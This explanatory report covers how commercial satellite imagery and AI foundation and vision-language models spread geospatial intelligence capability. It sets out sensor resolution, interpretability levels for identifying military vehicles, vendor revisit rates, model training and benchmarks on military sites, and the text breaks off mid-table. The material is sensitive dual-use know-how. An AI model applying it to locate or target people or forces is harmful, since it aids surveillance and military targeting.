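# Multimodal AI models for satellite imagery and the spread of geospatial intelligence

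## From satellite image to intelligence report

Geospatial intelligence is information about activity on the ground, drawn from images and other data tied to a location. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA, 2025) says it is used to warn of military threats, choose targets, check compliance with treaties, and keep ships and aircraft safe. The agency also helps rescue teams after floods and earthquakes. For most of the space age, only a few states could produce such intelligence from orbit, because only they owned the satellites and employed people trained to interpret the images.

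Companies now sell detailed satellite images to most customers who can pay. Multimodal AI models, which process several kinds of input such as photographs, radar images and text, can now find objects in a picture, compare pictures from different dates and answer written questions about them. How far these images and models spread geospatial intelligence to more governments and private groups depends on which steps in turning an image into intelligence have held people back.

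### The chain from request to report

Intelligence agencies treat the work as a sequence of steps. *Imagery Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service report for US legislators, lists them as tasking, processing, exploitation and dissemination, with the satellite collecting images after tasking.

Tasking means deciding which place to image, when, and with which sensor. Requests outnumber satellite passes, so somebody has to rank them. During collection, the satellite images the place and sends the data to a ground station. In processing, software turns the raw measurements into a picture, corrects distortions from terrain and viewing angle, and gives each pixel a latitude and longitude. In interpretation, which agencies call exploitation, a person studies the picture, compares it with earlier ones, and writes down what is there and what it may mean. Delivery, or dissemination, takes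 the report to whoever asked for it. The report often prompts a new request. When a detection by one sensor directs the next collection, agencies call it "tipping and cueing."

Interpretation has long been the slowest step in turning satellite images into intelligence. *IC21*, a 1996 congressional study, predicted that image analysis would become the bottleneck unless software did some of the recognition. Robert Cardillo, who directed NGA in the late 2010s, told Federal News Network that under the older practice, either a person examined a new image under a microscope and wrote down what was in it, or the image went into the library unread. By then, the US company Planet was taking 1.5 million pictures a day. In *Remarks as prepared for Robert Cardillo*, he estimated that reading 20 years of commercial imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. The Federal News Network article gives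 the agency's estimate as six million.

Both numbers are poor guides to staffing because they assume that somebody must look at every image, when most images show empty sea, desert or farmland, and because they came from an agency making the case for automation. How analysts spend their days is better evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, Lopez reported that Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, estimated that analysts may spend as much as half their time on familiar activity at familiar places. Harder questions, such as where an adversary might stage an invasion, can take months to answer, according to Nextgov's 2024 article *How AI is turning satellite imagery into a window on the future*.

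The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency expects the volume of available data to triple over the next decade. Its main response is Maven, a programme the US Department of Defense began in 2017. Maven's software marks objects in images and video, so analysts start from a list of candidates. BlackSky, a US satellite company, runs its detection software on each new image as it arrives from the satellite, before the customer receives it.

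### What each sensor records

Optical sensors record reflected sunlight. A panchromatic sensor collects it in one broad band and produces a sharp black-and-white image. A multispectral sensor splits the light into several colour bands, usually with coarser pixels. WorldView-4, a commercial satellite that stopped working in 2019, had 31 cm panchromatic pixels and 1.24 m multispectral ones, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. Hyperspectral sensors record hundreds of narrow bands, which helps analysts tell one material from another. Optical images are the easiest for a person to read, but clouds and roofs block the view, and only a few satellites can photograph even brightly lit places at night.

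Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) creates images from a moving platform and works at night and through cloud. The satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes. A small antenna alone would produce a very blurred image. The Finnish company ICEYE, for example, flies 3.2-metre antennas at an altitude of about 570 km, and at their 3 cm wavelength the beam covers roughly 6 km of ground along the flight path. To sharpen the image, the satellite records echoes from the same spot at many points along its path, and software combines them as if one antenna several kilometres long had received them all.

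Radar images with finer detail cover less ground. The European Space Agency's *About ICEYE* lists resolutions of 1 m over a square 5 km on a side, 3 m across a strip 30 km wide, and up to 15 m over a scene 100 km wide. Reading radar images also takes special training. Metal corners look very bright, calm water looks black, tall objects lean towards the satellite, and a grainy interference pattern called speckle covers the whole scene. Processing can average the speckle away but lowers the resolution somewhat. Vehicles that move during the exposure smear or show up in the wrong place.

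Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that objects give off. They work at night and can show that an engine is warm. But clouds block them, a cold vehicle blends into its surroundings, and each pixel usually covers much more ground than a pixel in an optical image. Governments also use infrared satellites to watch wide regions for bursts of heat such as missile launches.

Radio-frequency satellites pick up transmissions from ships' radars, radios and beacons instead of taking pictures. Operators locate the transmitter by comparing how the signal reaches different receivers. This works in any weather and over wide areas, but it can't detect a ship whose crew has switched off its transmitters. Defense One's *A boom in space-based intelligence is coming. Can ground networks keep up?* (2024) describes radar, thermal and radio data arriving alongside photographs in growing volume. Combining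 these sources is useful because each has different gaps. For example, radar can still detect a ship that is under cloud and not transmitting.

### Pixels on target

How much an optical image can show depends first on its ground sample distance (GSD), the width on the ground of one image pixel. For a camera pointing straight down,

GSD = H × p / f

where H is the satellite's altitude, p is the detector pitch (the spacing of the light-sensitive elements in the camera) and f is the focal length of the telescope. WorldView-4 had 31 cm pixels from 617 km. With a detector pitch of 8 micrometres, that takes a focal length of about 16 metres, which engineers fit into a satellite by folding the light path with mirrors. The Chinese Jilin-1 GF-03D gives 75 cm pixels from 535 km, according to New Space Economy, an industry news site. At the same pitch it would need less than 6 metres, one reason why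 a satellite with coarser pixels can be so much lighter and cheaper.

Each pixel covers less ground when the satellite flies lower, and more when the camera tilts sideways, because the ground is then farther away. Smaller detectors help only up to a point, because diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through the telescope's opening, blurs fine detail unless the mirror is wide.

Take a lorry 12 metres long and 3 metres wide:

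| GSD | Pixels along its length | Pixels across its width | Pixels on the whole lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 m | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 m | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 0.3 m | 40 | 10 | 400 |

Detection means noticing that an object is there, classification means naming its general class, and identification means naming its exact type. At a ground sample distance (GSD) of 10 m, as in the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, a lorry fills less than half of a pixel and its colour mixes with that of the road. At 3 m it may stand out on bare ground as a short line, which is enough for detection, though a shipping container would look the same. At 0.75 m it has an outline, and its proportions distinguish it from a tank or a car. At 0.3 m the cab and the load each cover many pixels, and a trained analyst may be able to name the type. Identification can still fail at this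 resolution, because related types often differ only in small fittings, and a fitting half a metre wide spans fewer than two pixels.

### The interpretability scale

US agencies' standard measure of what an analyst can learn from an image is the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9. It originated with a joint team formed in 1972. According to SpaceNews, negotiators and monitors from outside the profession had begun to need to know what an image could show, and analysts would soon have to compare film with digital images. *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997) gives as the technical reason for the scale that simple physical measures such as resolution predict interpretability poorly.

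*National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*, a public copy of the criteria from the Federation of American Scientists, defines each level by the tasks an analyst can perform with the image. At level 3, an analyst can tell whether a large aircraft has straight or swept wings. Level 4 is enough to identify large fighters by type, level 6 to distinguish models of the same helicopter, and level 9 to read number plates.

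Each level also corresponds to a range of ground resolved distance, the smallest separation at which two objects can be told apart. Level 4 covers 1.2 to 2.5 m and level 7 covers 0.2 to 0.4 m. Ground resolved distance is usually larger than GSD because haze, contrast and optical quality also affect it. On its *Gen-3* page, BlackSky rates its 35 cm images at "NIIRS-5+", whereas a resolved distance of 35 cm would belong at level 7, so a buyer who goes by pixel size alone will expect too much detail.

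The criteria also differ by sensor, and IEEE's *Image Interpretability Rating Scale* (2022) lists them in separate columns. At level 4, an analyst can use a visible-light image to name the general type of tracked vehicles in a group, a radar image to detect individual vehicles in a row at a known motor pool, or an infrared image to detect warm vehicles in a garrison. At level 6, an analyst can use a multispectral image to detect camouflage netting big enough to cover a tank.

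The condition "at a known motor pool" shows that the criterion relies on what the analyst already knows about the place, as many of the others do. At level 2, where the resolved distance is 4.5 m or more, an experienced analyst can still identify one type of Soviet air-defence site from its road pattern and layout. NIIRS therefore rates what a trained person can do, and a model's performance at a given level has to be measured separately. *National imagery interpretation rating system and the probabilities of detection* (Driggers, Cox and Kelley, 1997) linked the scale to the probabilities of detecting, recognising and identifying an object, which designers of ground-vehicle sensors use. These probabilities are closer to how researchers test AI systems, which find some targets and miss others.

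### Who sells images in 2026

Buyers compare suppliers on resolution and revisit rate, which is how often a satellite or constellation can image the same place. Most of the figures below come from the sellers.

| Company | Sensor | Resolution | Revisit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet (US) | Optical | 3 m for broad coverage, 50 cm for chosen places | Near-daily at 3 m, several times a day at 50 cm |
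| Vantor (US, formerly Maxar) | Optical | 30 cm | 15 times a day |
| BlackSky (US) | Optical | 35 cm | Hourly |
| Chang Guang (China) | Optical | 30 cm to 1.2 m | 6 or 40 times a day, depending on the source |
| ICEYE (Finland) | SAR | Up to 16 cm | 5 to 10 times a day |

Planet's *Our Constellations* also announces a new fleet, Owl, that would provide near-daily images in the 1 m class, and Planet's *Pelican Delivers the Details* promises 30 cm images from the next generation of its sharpest satellites. If Owl works as planned, the lorry in the example above would cover 36 pixels instead of 4 in routine daily coverage. Vantor sells images from its own ten satellites and resells images from the Satellogic constellation and radar capacity from Umbra, another US company. Airbus sells 30 cm images from its Pléiades Neo satellites and plans to launch the first satellite of a 20 cm class successor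 in early 2028 (Airbus, 2026). The figures for ICEYE come from ICEYE (2026), which counted 76 satellites launched by July, and from slides by Tolpekin, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

Revisit figures for Chang Guang's satellites vary widely by source. CCTV+'s *China's commercial satellites drive major changes in daily life* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, says the company's 144 Jilin-1 satellites can observe any point on the globe about 40 times a day. Apollo Mapping, which resells the images, offers up to six. The larger number probably counts every satellite at any angle, and the reseller's page may be older. For a customer who needs sharp pictures, six is the safer assumption. The fleet is still growing, and China in Space's *CGSTL Deploys Eight Imaging Satellite With Non-Earth Target Capabilites [Kinetica-1 Y12]* reports eight more satellites in April 2026, with pixels of about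 0.5 m and AI processing on board.

A state can obtain all this without owning a satellite. Customers used to find a supplier, negotiate a contract and hire analysts to handle the raw files. Now SkyFi, a Texas-based marketplace, lets them order from more than 50 suppliers through one interface, according to New Space Economy (2026). CPM Defence Network's *SkyFi* (2026) reports that armed forces are using private suppliers more. BlackSky offers governments shared capacity, a guaranteed subscription or a complete system of their own. Finland signed a €158 million contract with ICEYE in 2024 and Poland one worth $227 million in 2025, at a time when several NATO governments had concluded that subscribing was faster and cheaper than building.

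Some customers later get their own satellites. In *Iceye launches six new SAR satellites*, Rozouvan and Barreira (2026) describe a launch that served the Polish armed forces and the Portuguese air force. Even the United States, which has the most capable spy satellites, buys commercial images. In *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips*, Novelly (2026) reports that the US purchases also covered a Chinese naval fleet.

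### Access, skill and speed

Few users have had satellite intelligence because it requires access to images, skill in reading them, and speed. The market has done most to widen access to images, but governments can still restrict what companies sell and to whom.

The skill to interpret satellite images is harder to buy than the images. Luke Fischer, SkyFi's chief executive, says that imagery is close to a commodity and that customers want answers. Analysis services already make up about 41% of the market, according to New Space Economy. AI models that learn from large stocks of unlabelled images could replace some of the training that human analysts need, but Troy Tomon, a Planet executive, cautioned in 2024 that such models needed experts to keep training them.

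The time from an event to a report on it depends on satellite passes, downlink and analysis. With fifteen evenly spaced passes a day, one every 96 minutes, the average wait for an image would be 48 minutes. Vantor's fastest downlink adds 15 minutes, so about an hour passes before anyone looks at the image, and by then a lorry on a good road could be 60 km away. Real waits are longer on average because passes bunch together and cloud spoils some images. The hour hardly matters when the subject is a building site or an airfield, where most of the delay is the analyst's time. Faster analysis helps in tracking a moving vehicle only if the next pass comes soon enough.

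## How models learn from unlabelled satellite images

Before an AI model can take over some of an analyst's work interpreting images, it must learn what things look like from above. The older method is to show it thousands of labelled images, in which a person has marked every ship, building or field. Researchers have never had enough labelled overhead images.

### Why labels are scarce

Labelling satellite images takes more skill than labelling everyday photographs, and a single image may contain dozens of small objects. DIOR, a public test set for object detection, has 23,463 images with 192,472 marked objects in 20 classes, such as ships and storage tanks. At an assumed 30 seconds per object, marking them would take one person about 1,600 hours, not including time to check the work. Some labels also need a measurement on the ground, as Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) point out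 in *AlphaEarth Foundations*. Labelled examples of rare objects are even harder to collect, since few images of them may exist.

*CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists two widely used labelled collections with 132,716 and 590,326 images. A labelled overhead collection first passed one million images in 2021, matching the scale of ImageNet-1K, the standard set of everyday photographs. By then, Planet's satellites were already taking more than a million unlabelled pictures every day.

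Self-supervised pre-training uses unlabelled images by making the model predict or match parts of the data. For example, a researcher can hide part of an image and train the model to predict it, using the hidden part as the correct answer. Researchers train models this way because a network can do the exercise well only by representing shapes, textures and layouts, which later tasks also need.

The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, so that similar images get similar lists. Once trained, the network serves as a "backbone". A user adds a small output network, called a head, and trains it on labelled examples. The user can keep the backbone frozen, leaving its parameters unchanged, or fine-tune it by adjusting them too. A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks in this way.

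### The images behind CGEarthEye

The Chinese satellite company Chang Guang presented its own foundation model, CGEarthEye, in July 2025. Yi and colleagues, most of whom work at the company, trained it on about 15 million images from the company's Jilin-1 satellites, at 0.75 m per pixel.

A random sample of the Earth would contain mostly sea, desert and forest. To avoid this, the team divided the globe into cells of 1 km by 1 km and gave each cell three attributes: its main land cover (seven types, such as cropland and built-up area), its elevation in steps of 500 m, and its region, meaning a county inside China and a country elsewhere. Cells that share all three form a group. The number of cells the team drew from each group was

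n = M × W × (cells in the group / all cells with that land cover)

where M is the total to sample and W is a weight for the land cover type. Suppose M is 8 million, cropland has a weight of 0.2, and one group contains a ten-thousandth of all cropland cells. The team would then draw 160 cells from it. Raising W for built-up land brings in more towns, while the fraction at the end keeps each region and altitude in proportion.

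About half of the images in the collection show China. Yi and colleagues sampled 2.015 million Chinese locations once in each quarter of 2023, which makes 8.06 million images. The other 7.985 million images come from annual mosaics and each show a different location outside China. (The total is about 16 million, slightly more than the headline figure.) The sample covers about one square kilometre in five in China and roughly one in 17 on land elsewhere. Yi and colleagues describe the collection as global with quarterly sampling, but they sampled only the Chinese locations quarterly.

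### Teacher, student and three losses

CGEarthEye comes in five sizes, from 22 million to 1.1 billion parameters. All are vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and compute how much each patch should use information from every other patch. The patches are 14 pixels wide, or 10.5 m on the ground at this resolution, so a lorry 12 m long and 3 m wide has about a third of a patch's area.

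Training uses two copies of the same network, a teacher and a student. Software makes 15 versions of each image: two large crops, the same two crops with 10% to 50% of their area hidden, eight small crops, and three views of the same place in other seasons where these exist. It also varies brightness and colour and flips some versions. The teacher receives only the two complete large crops. The student receives the other 13 versions and has to reproduce the teacher's output from them.

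A loss is a number that measures how far the student is from that goal, and training lowers it. The loss for crops is

L_crops = −Σ p_t log p_s

where p_t and p_s are the teacher's and the student's outputs for the whole image, each a list of probabilities over categories that nobody has named. Suppose the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three categories. A student that gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.83, and one that gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 has a loss of 1.97. To get a low loss from a small crop, the student has to work out from a piece of quayside that the larger picture shows a port.

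L_seasons has the same form but compares the teacher's output with the student's output for the same place in another quarter. It trains the network to produce similar outputs for a field under snow and the same field in July. It also rewards the network for ignoring other changes between quarters, which may be a drawback for users who want to detect them.

L_patches trains the student to match the teacher's output for each hidden patch, which the teacher produces from the full image. This makes the embedding useful for outlining objects as well as describing whole scenes. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three losses.

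Only the student learns from the loss. After each step, the software moves the teacher slightly towards the student:

θ_t = m × θ_(t−1) + (1 − m) × θ_s

Here θ_t and θ_(t−1) are the teacher's parameters now and one step earlier, θ_s are the student's, and m is 0.992. The teacher is therefore a moving average of past students, and each student's weight in it halves about every 86 steps. The slow update helps prevent collapse, in which both networks give the same output for every image and so agree without learning anything.

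### Scores with a frozen backbone

Yi and colleagues tested the largest model on ten public benchmarks with its backbone frozen, training only the head on each benchmark's labels. Most of the models they compared it with had the advantage of full fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Task | CGEarthEye, frozen | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC-45 | Scene type | 95.84 | 96.32 (SkySense) |
| AID | Scene type | 97.60 | 97.68 (SkySense) |
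| DIOR | Object detection | 82.62 | 81.10 (MTP) |
| DIOR-R | Detection with tilted boxes | 75.20 | 74.54 (MTP) |
| LoveDA | Land cover | 56.67 | 54.17 (MTP) |
| iSAID | Object outlines | 69.51 | 70.91 (SkySense) |
| Potsdam | Land cover | 93.53 | 93.99 (SkySense) |
| LEVIR-CD | Building change | 92.46 | 92.67 (MTP) |
| SYSU-CD | Urban change | 83.47 | 83.35 (CACG-Net) |
| CDD | Land cover change | 98.04 | 98.37 (MTP) |

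The frozen model leads on four of the ten benchmarks, although the abstract claims the best results throughout. With fine-tuning, it also leads on the two scene-type benchmarks, with a margin of 0.01 points on AID.

The detection scores are mean average precision, which combines recall (the share of real targets a system finds) and precision (the share of its alerts that are real) and averages the result over all classes. On DIOR, CGEarthEye scored 82.62, while MTP and SkySense, two other models pre-trained for overhead images, scored 81.10 and 78.73. Yi and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a Meta backbone trained on ordinary web photographs, which scored 80.20 with its weights frozen. DINOv2 beat SkySense without training on Jilin-1 images, so part of CGEarthEye's lead over SkySense probably comes from the detection head rather than the satellite images. The 2.4-point gap between CGEarthEye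 and DINOv2 is a better estimate of what the images added.

Scores for this task need particular care when copied between papers, because papers use the name "mean average precision" for different measures. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) left DIOR out of their comparison for this reason when they audited 152 papers in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*. On the benchmarks they kept, they found 47 cases in which the scores reported for the same model on the same test differed by at least five points. One model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another.

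Yi and colleagues also counted construction cranes in a district of Shenzhen. The 86-million-parameter version found 83% of 253 cranes, and 95% of its alerts were real. YOLOv8, a common detector, found 75%, and 88% of its alerts were real. Counting cranes is closer to an analyst's work than a benchmark is, but it needed 24,887 labelled images from major Chinese cities, and the test area was another Chinese city imaged by the same satellites.

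Model size matters most when the task is hard and the backbone stays frozen. On fMoW, a set of images classified by how each site is used, the smallest version scored 48.6% and the largest 89.8%. On AID, an easier dataset, the two were about three points apart. The larger version is also practical to run, since it searched about 5,600 square kilometres an hour for objects on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, an area the size of Belgium would take about five and a half hours.

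### What the training cost

The team ran 16 Nvidia A800 chips for 150 days, a total of 57,600 chip-hours. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. Renting the chips would cost $86,400 at an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, or $172,800 at $3, and a small company could afford either. According to Yi and colleagues, SkySense was trained on more than 80 servers with eight chips each, at least 40 times as many chips.

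The estimate leaves out salaries, storage, and any failed or preparatory runs outside the 150 days. These omissions can be large. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) reports 61,440 chip-hours for one training run of its biggest model and roughly 9 million for the whole project, about 146 times as much.

The most important omission is the cost of the images, which Chang Guang already owned. If each image covers a square kilometre, an outside buyer paying an assumed $5 per square kilometre would spend $75 million on 15 million images. Even at a hundredth of that price, they would cost $750,000, almost nine times the lower estimate for the chips. Developers without a satellite fleet or a large imagery contract have mostly used the free but much coarser Sentinel images.

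### Other routes

Masked reconstruction is the simplest alternative to training with teacher and student networks. It hides patches of an image and trains a network to fill in the missing pixel values. NASA and IBM's Prithvi models are trained this way on series of images taken on different dates, with 30 m pixels, so they also learn how places change through the year.

*How do Self-Supervised Remote Sensing Vision Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Romero, Lv and Karimzadeh, 2026) compared six models from different families. Reconstruction models did well at estimating physical quantities such as the amount of vegetation, and worse at naming what a scene contains. Models trained to match different views of a scene, as CGEarthEye was, tended to show the reverse. The models also differed in size and training data, which makes it harder to attribute these results to the training method,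 but the ranking of three models that shared both still changed from task to task.

Other developers train models on several sensors together, which suits places that are often cloudy. CROMA learns to match radar and optical images of the same place. TerraMind, from IBM, the European Space Agency and others, was trained on 500 billion tokens (small units of data) and can generate one kind of data from another (Jakubik, Yang and colleagues, *TerraMind*, 2025). In Romero and colleagues' tests, TerraMind usually ranked near the top, but it came last at mapping small farms, scoring 12.5 when most others scored above 30.

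Users of Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations do not need to run the model, because Google has published its embeddings. Brown and colleagues combined data from many sensors into one 64-byte embedding for each 10 m cell of land for each year from 2017 to 2024. A user who knows the location of one oil palm plantation can look up its embedding and search for cells with similar ones. The embeddings work better for building sites and land use than for vehicles, because a lorry fills less than half of a cell and moves many times a year.

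For sharp images, the most important public alternative to CGEarthEye is the satellite version of Meta's DINOv3. Meta pre-trained it on 493 million images from Maxar (now Vantor) with 0.6 m pixels. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run the model, though the licence bars military use. Chang Guang's team promised to publish CGEarthEye's weights too. Corley and colleagues found that 39% of the papers they audited released no weights.

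In a comparison that bears on the value of Chang Guang's images, Meta's researchers also trained one model on satellite images and a matching one on web photographs, then froze both. The satellite model estimated tree height more accurately, with an average error of 2.02 m against 2.17 m, while the web model was better at finding objects, scoring 80.5 against 76.6 on DIOR. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, found the same pattern among 100 models tested with identical code. General vision models led on sharp colour images, with the best specialised model 1.5 to 4 points behind, but specialised models led on images with extra colour bands that ordinary photographs lack. Many differences were small, and the margins of error overlapped in 73% of comparisons among the ten best models at classifying images.

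This weakens the case that a good backbone requires a private image archive. CGEarthEye beat DINOv2, but DINOv3 appeared a month after Chang Guang's paper, and the two published DIOR scores are not directly comparable because they come from different detection heads. A group with no satellites can download a backbone trained on web photographs and expect results close to those of a specialised one. It still needs images of the area it wants to monitor and labels for the things it wants to detect.

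### How few labels a new class needs

*The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how many labels a new task takes, using ship detection in radar images. A coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 12 hours to build a detector without human help. With all 3,090 training images labelled, the detector reached an average precision of 68.7. With 36 images labelled (about 1%) and the rest unlabelled, it reached 50.2, or 73% of that score. Mask R-CNN, a standard method from 2017, scores 54.0 with all the labels.

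The figure of 36 leaves out some of the labels the agent used, because it could also test each attempt against a separate set of 552 labelled images and keep the best one. To check how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues turned to a different task, mapping land cover, and limited the labels to ten image tiles in total, nine for training and one for testing. The result was 58.9, slightly above the 57.8 of a standard network trained on every label. A user may therefore need only a few labels for checking, though the team did not repeat this test for ships.

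Pre-training accounted for only part of the saving, because the agent also used self-training, in which a model labels the unlabelled images and a new model learns from those labels. In a land-cover experiment with six labelled tiles, removing self-training and similar reuse lowered the score from 59.0 to 53.7.

Studies of frozen embeddings also suggest that models pretrained on unlabelled images need fewer labels. In *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026), a simple classifier using published embeddings and 10% of the labels mapped French crops better than a conventional network trained on all of them, when the network used merged images instead of the full time series. In *Cryo-Bench* (2026), a set of tests on ice and glaciers, foundation models kept 92.5% of their accuracy with 10% of the labels, a modest advantage over the 86.1% that a conventional network kept.

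AlphaEarth's advantage over the next-best method shrank as labels became fewer, contrary to the idea that pre-training helps most when labels are fewest. Its errors were about 24% smaller with hundreds of labels, 10% smaller with ten labels per class, and 4% smaller with one. A single example shows little of the variation within a class, however good the embedding.

An analyst with a new object class can now use a few dozen marked images to build a first detector that produces candidates to check. Matching the accuracy of a mature system still takes hundreds or thousands of images. Building a detector also takes less skill than it used to. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched the 50.2 on a single chip, and its runs on the full-label tasks cost $7 to $27 in model fees.

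### Where transfer breaks

Pre-training helps when the new images resemble the old ones, but a change of sensor can undo that benefit in ways that are hard to notice. As Lehmann and colleagues explain, a network that expects red, green and blue will still run if a file stores blue first, but it will treat blue as red. They also found that the way software rescales pixel values before they reach the model could change a score by up to 37.5 points.

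Resolution also affects how well a model transfers. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025), researchers applied a model trained on 10 m to 20 m pixels to images from a satellite with 75 m pixels. Cloud detection got much worse, though flood mapping improved slightly. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when their agent tried using DINOv3 to map crops from series of Sentinel-2 images. The frozen backbone scored 27.2 in the agent's checks, while networks the agent trained from scratch for the task scored 52.2.

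Differences between regions are easy to confuse with differences in season. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, took a version of Prithvi that its makers had fine-tuned on about 5,000 samples from the United States and ran it unchanged on 37 areas in 12 countries. Average accuracy fell from 65% in the United States to 40% in Europe. When the team kept the place fixed and changed only the image dates, accuracy fell sharply if the dates no longer matched the local growing season, so much of the apparent loss from crossing continents came from timing.

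The model's confidence stayed high while this happened. Between 12% and 51% of each affected scene had labels that were confident and almost always wrong, so the confidence scores alone would not have warned a user. Kolluru and colleagues did get a warning by running the model several times with random parts of it switched off and checking whether the answers agreed. This measure of uncertainty rose in all eight of their tests.

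*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) kept the place and the sensor the same but simulated poorer atmospheric conditions or a degraded instrument, and the ranking of the models changed in most cases. A buyer who picks the model that scores best on clean benchmark images may therefore pick the wrong one for hazy images.

Labels from a new place restore much of the performance a model loses there. Zhao and colleagues left the 2023 earthquake in Turkey out of a training set on disaster damage. The agent's model, trained only on other disasters, scored 44.5 on the Turkish images. With 300 labelled pairs of images from the earthquake, it scored 54.0. An established method scored lower even with every available label.

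## Questioning satellite images in ordinary language

A detector built on a pre-trained backbone finds only the classes people have labelled for it. Models that link images to text remove this limit. A user can type "a port with several large ships" and get matching images, or submit an image and ask how many ships it shows. The quality of the answers varies widely with the kind of question.

### Matching images to captions

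Contrastive training is the simplest way to join text to imagery. It uses pairs of images and captions. One network turns the image into an embedding v, and another turns the caption into an embedding u of the same length. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Training raises this score for true pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. Silva, Magalhães and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Effective Encoder Model for Vision and Language Tasks*, use the standard loss. For caption i in a batch of pairs it is

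L_i = −log [ exp(cos(u_i, v_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(u_i, v_j) / τ) ]

where j runs over every image in the batch and τ is a small number called the temperature. The loss is low only when a caption is much closer to its own image than to the others. Training also applies the same loss in the other direction, from each image to all the captions.

A model trained this way can label an image without any training for the task. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers instead of several hundred, and an image had the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The user offers three captions: "a port" at (0.8, 0.6), "an airfield" at (0, 1) and "farmland" at (1, 0). All four embeddings have length 1, so each cosine is a sum of products, which gives 0.96 for the port, 0.80 for the airfield and 0.60 for farmland. The model divides each cosine by τ, here 0.1, takes the exponential, and divides that by the total of all three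 exponentials. The results are about 81%, 16% and 2%, so it labels the image a port. The user can add a class by typing another caption.

These percentages only compare the captions supplied, so they would still add up to 100% if the image showed a quarry and no caption mentioned one. They also depend on the temperature. With τ at 0.05, the same embeddings give the port caption 96%.

The same score can rank all the images in an archive by how well they match a typed description. Silva and colleagues tried this with CLIP, OpenAI's general image-text model, on about 1,100 overhead images. The image belonging to a caption came first in 5.8% of searches and among the first ten in 28%. The test is strict because several airport images may fit the same caption equally well, but users should still expect to look through many results.

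### From captions to answers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A small connecting network converts the embeddings of the image's patches into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, based on the question and the image. Developers teach the vision-language model to follow requests by instruction tuning, which means training it on many examples of an image, a question and the desired answer.

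The model can mark a region in the same way, by writing coordinates. Silva and colleagues' model writes a box as four numbers between 0 and 100, which give two opposite corners as percentages of the image's width and height. One unit of width is 3 m on the ground in an image 1,000 pixels wide with a ground sample distance of 0.3 m, but 30 m in an image 10,000 pixels wide at the same ground sample distance, which is more than twice the length of a 12-metre lorry.

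Researchers usually score a predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. The same position error lowers the score more for a small object than for a large one. At 0.3 m per pixel, a lorry 12 m long and 3 m wide measures 40 by 10 pixels. A box of the right size that is shifted 3 pixels (0.9 m) across the lorry's width scores 0.54. With a shift of 4 pixels it scores 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5.

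Most research groups that want a model for overhead images fine-tune a general one. According to Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 120 image-text datasets in *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing*, this is because the datasets are usually too small to train a large model from scratch, and a model trained only on them would lack the broad abilities that general models learn from everyday pictures and text.

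Fine-tuning gives mixed results. *GEOBench-VLM* (Danish, Munir and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 models on more than 10,000 checked questions in 31 tasks. Most questions had five options, so guessing would score about 20%. LLaVA-OneVision, a general-purpose model, had the best overall score, 41.7%. EarthDial, a model built for overhead images, was best at recognising scenes (77%, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-4o). General-purpose models were best at naming types of ship and aircraft (59%, against 40% for EarthDial) and at counting (44% against 36%).

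Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoScope*, report that EarthDial scored below most of the general models tested on XLRS-Bench, a newer set of very large images, and that GeoChat, another model specialised for overhead images, scored below all of them. A specialised model is built on a general model that was available when its development began, so it can fall behind as general models improve.

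Specialised training has helped most with locating objects. *GeoSolver* (2026) describes a model tested on DIOR-RSVG, in which models draw a box around the object named in a phrase. At a strict overlap threshold of 0.75, 68.2% of its boxes were correct, compared with 35.5% for an earlier specialised model. Most of the commercial models in the comparison had an average overlap below 15%, but they were older than the ones people use now.

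### Describing a scene

In 2024, vision-language models described overhead images well but counted the objects in them badly. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Good at captioning, bad at counting*, tested GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images. It chose the correct name from five options for 67% of 602 American landmarks photographed from the air, and its captions were often more detailed than human-written ones. Its vehicle counts followed the true numbers moderately well (R² = 0.61, where 1 is perfect), but R² was 0.20 for trees and 0.08 for animals. For counts of destroyed buildings in images from before and after a disaster, R² was 0.10, and Zhang and Wang called the model unusable for disaster relief that depends on counts.

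Newer models recognise even unusual scenes fairly reliably. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 10,738 images of military sites in 24 countries, taken from Google Earth and commercial suppliers. The team, which includes researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, tested 43 vision-language models, mostly on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%.

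| Task | Best score | Best model | Average of 43 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad type of site | 81.7 | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 |
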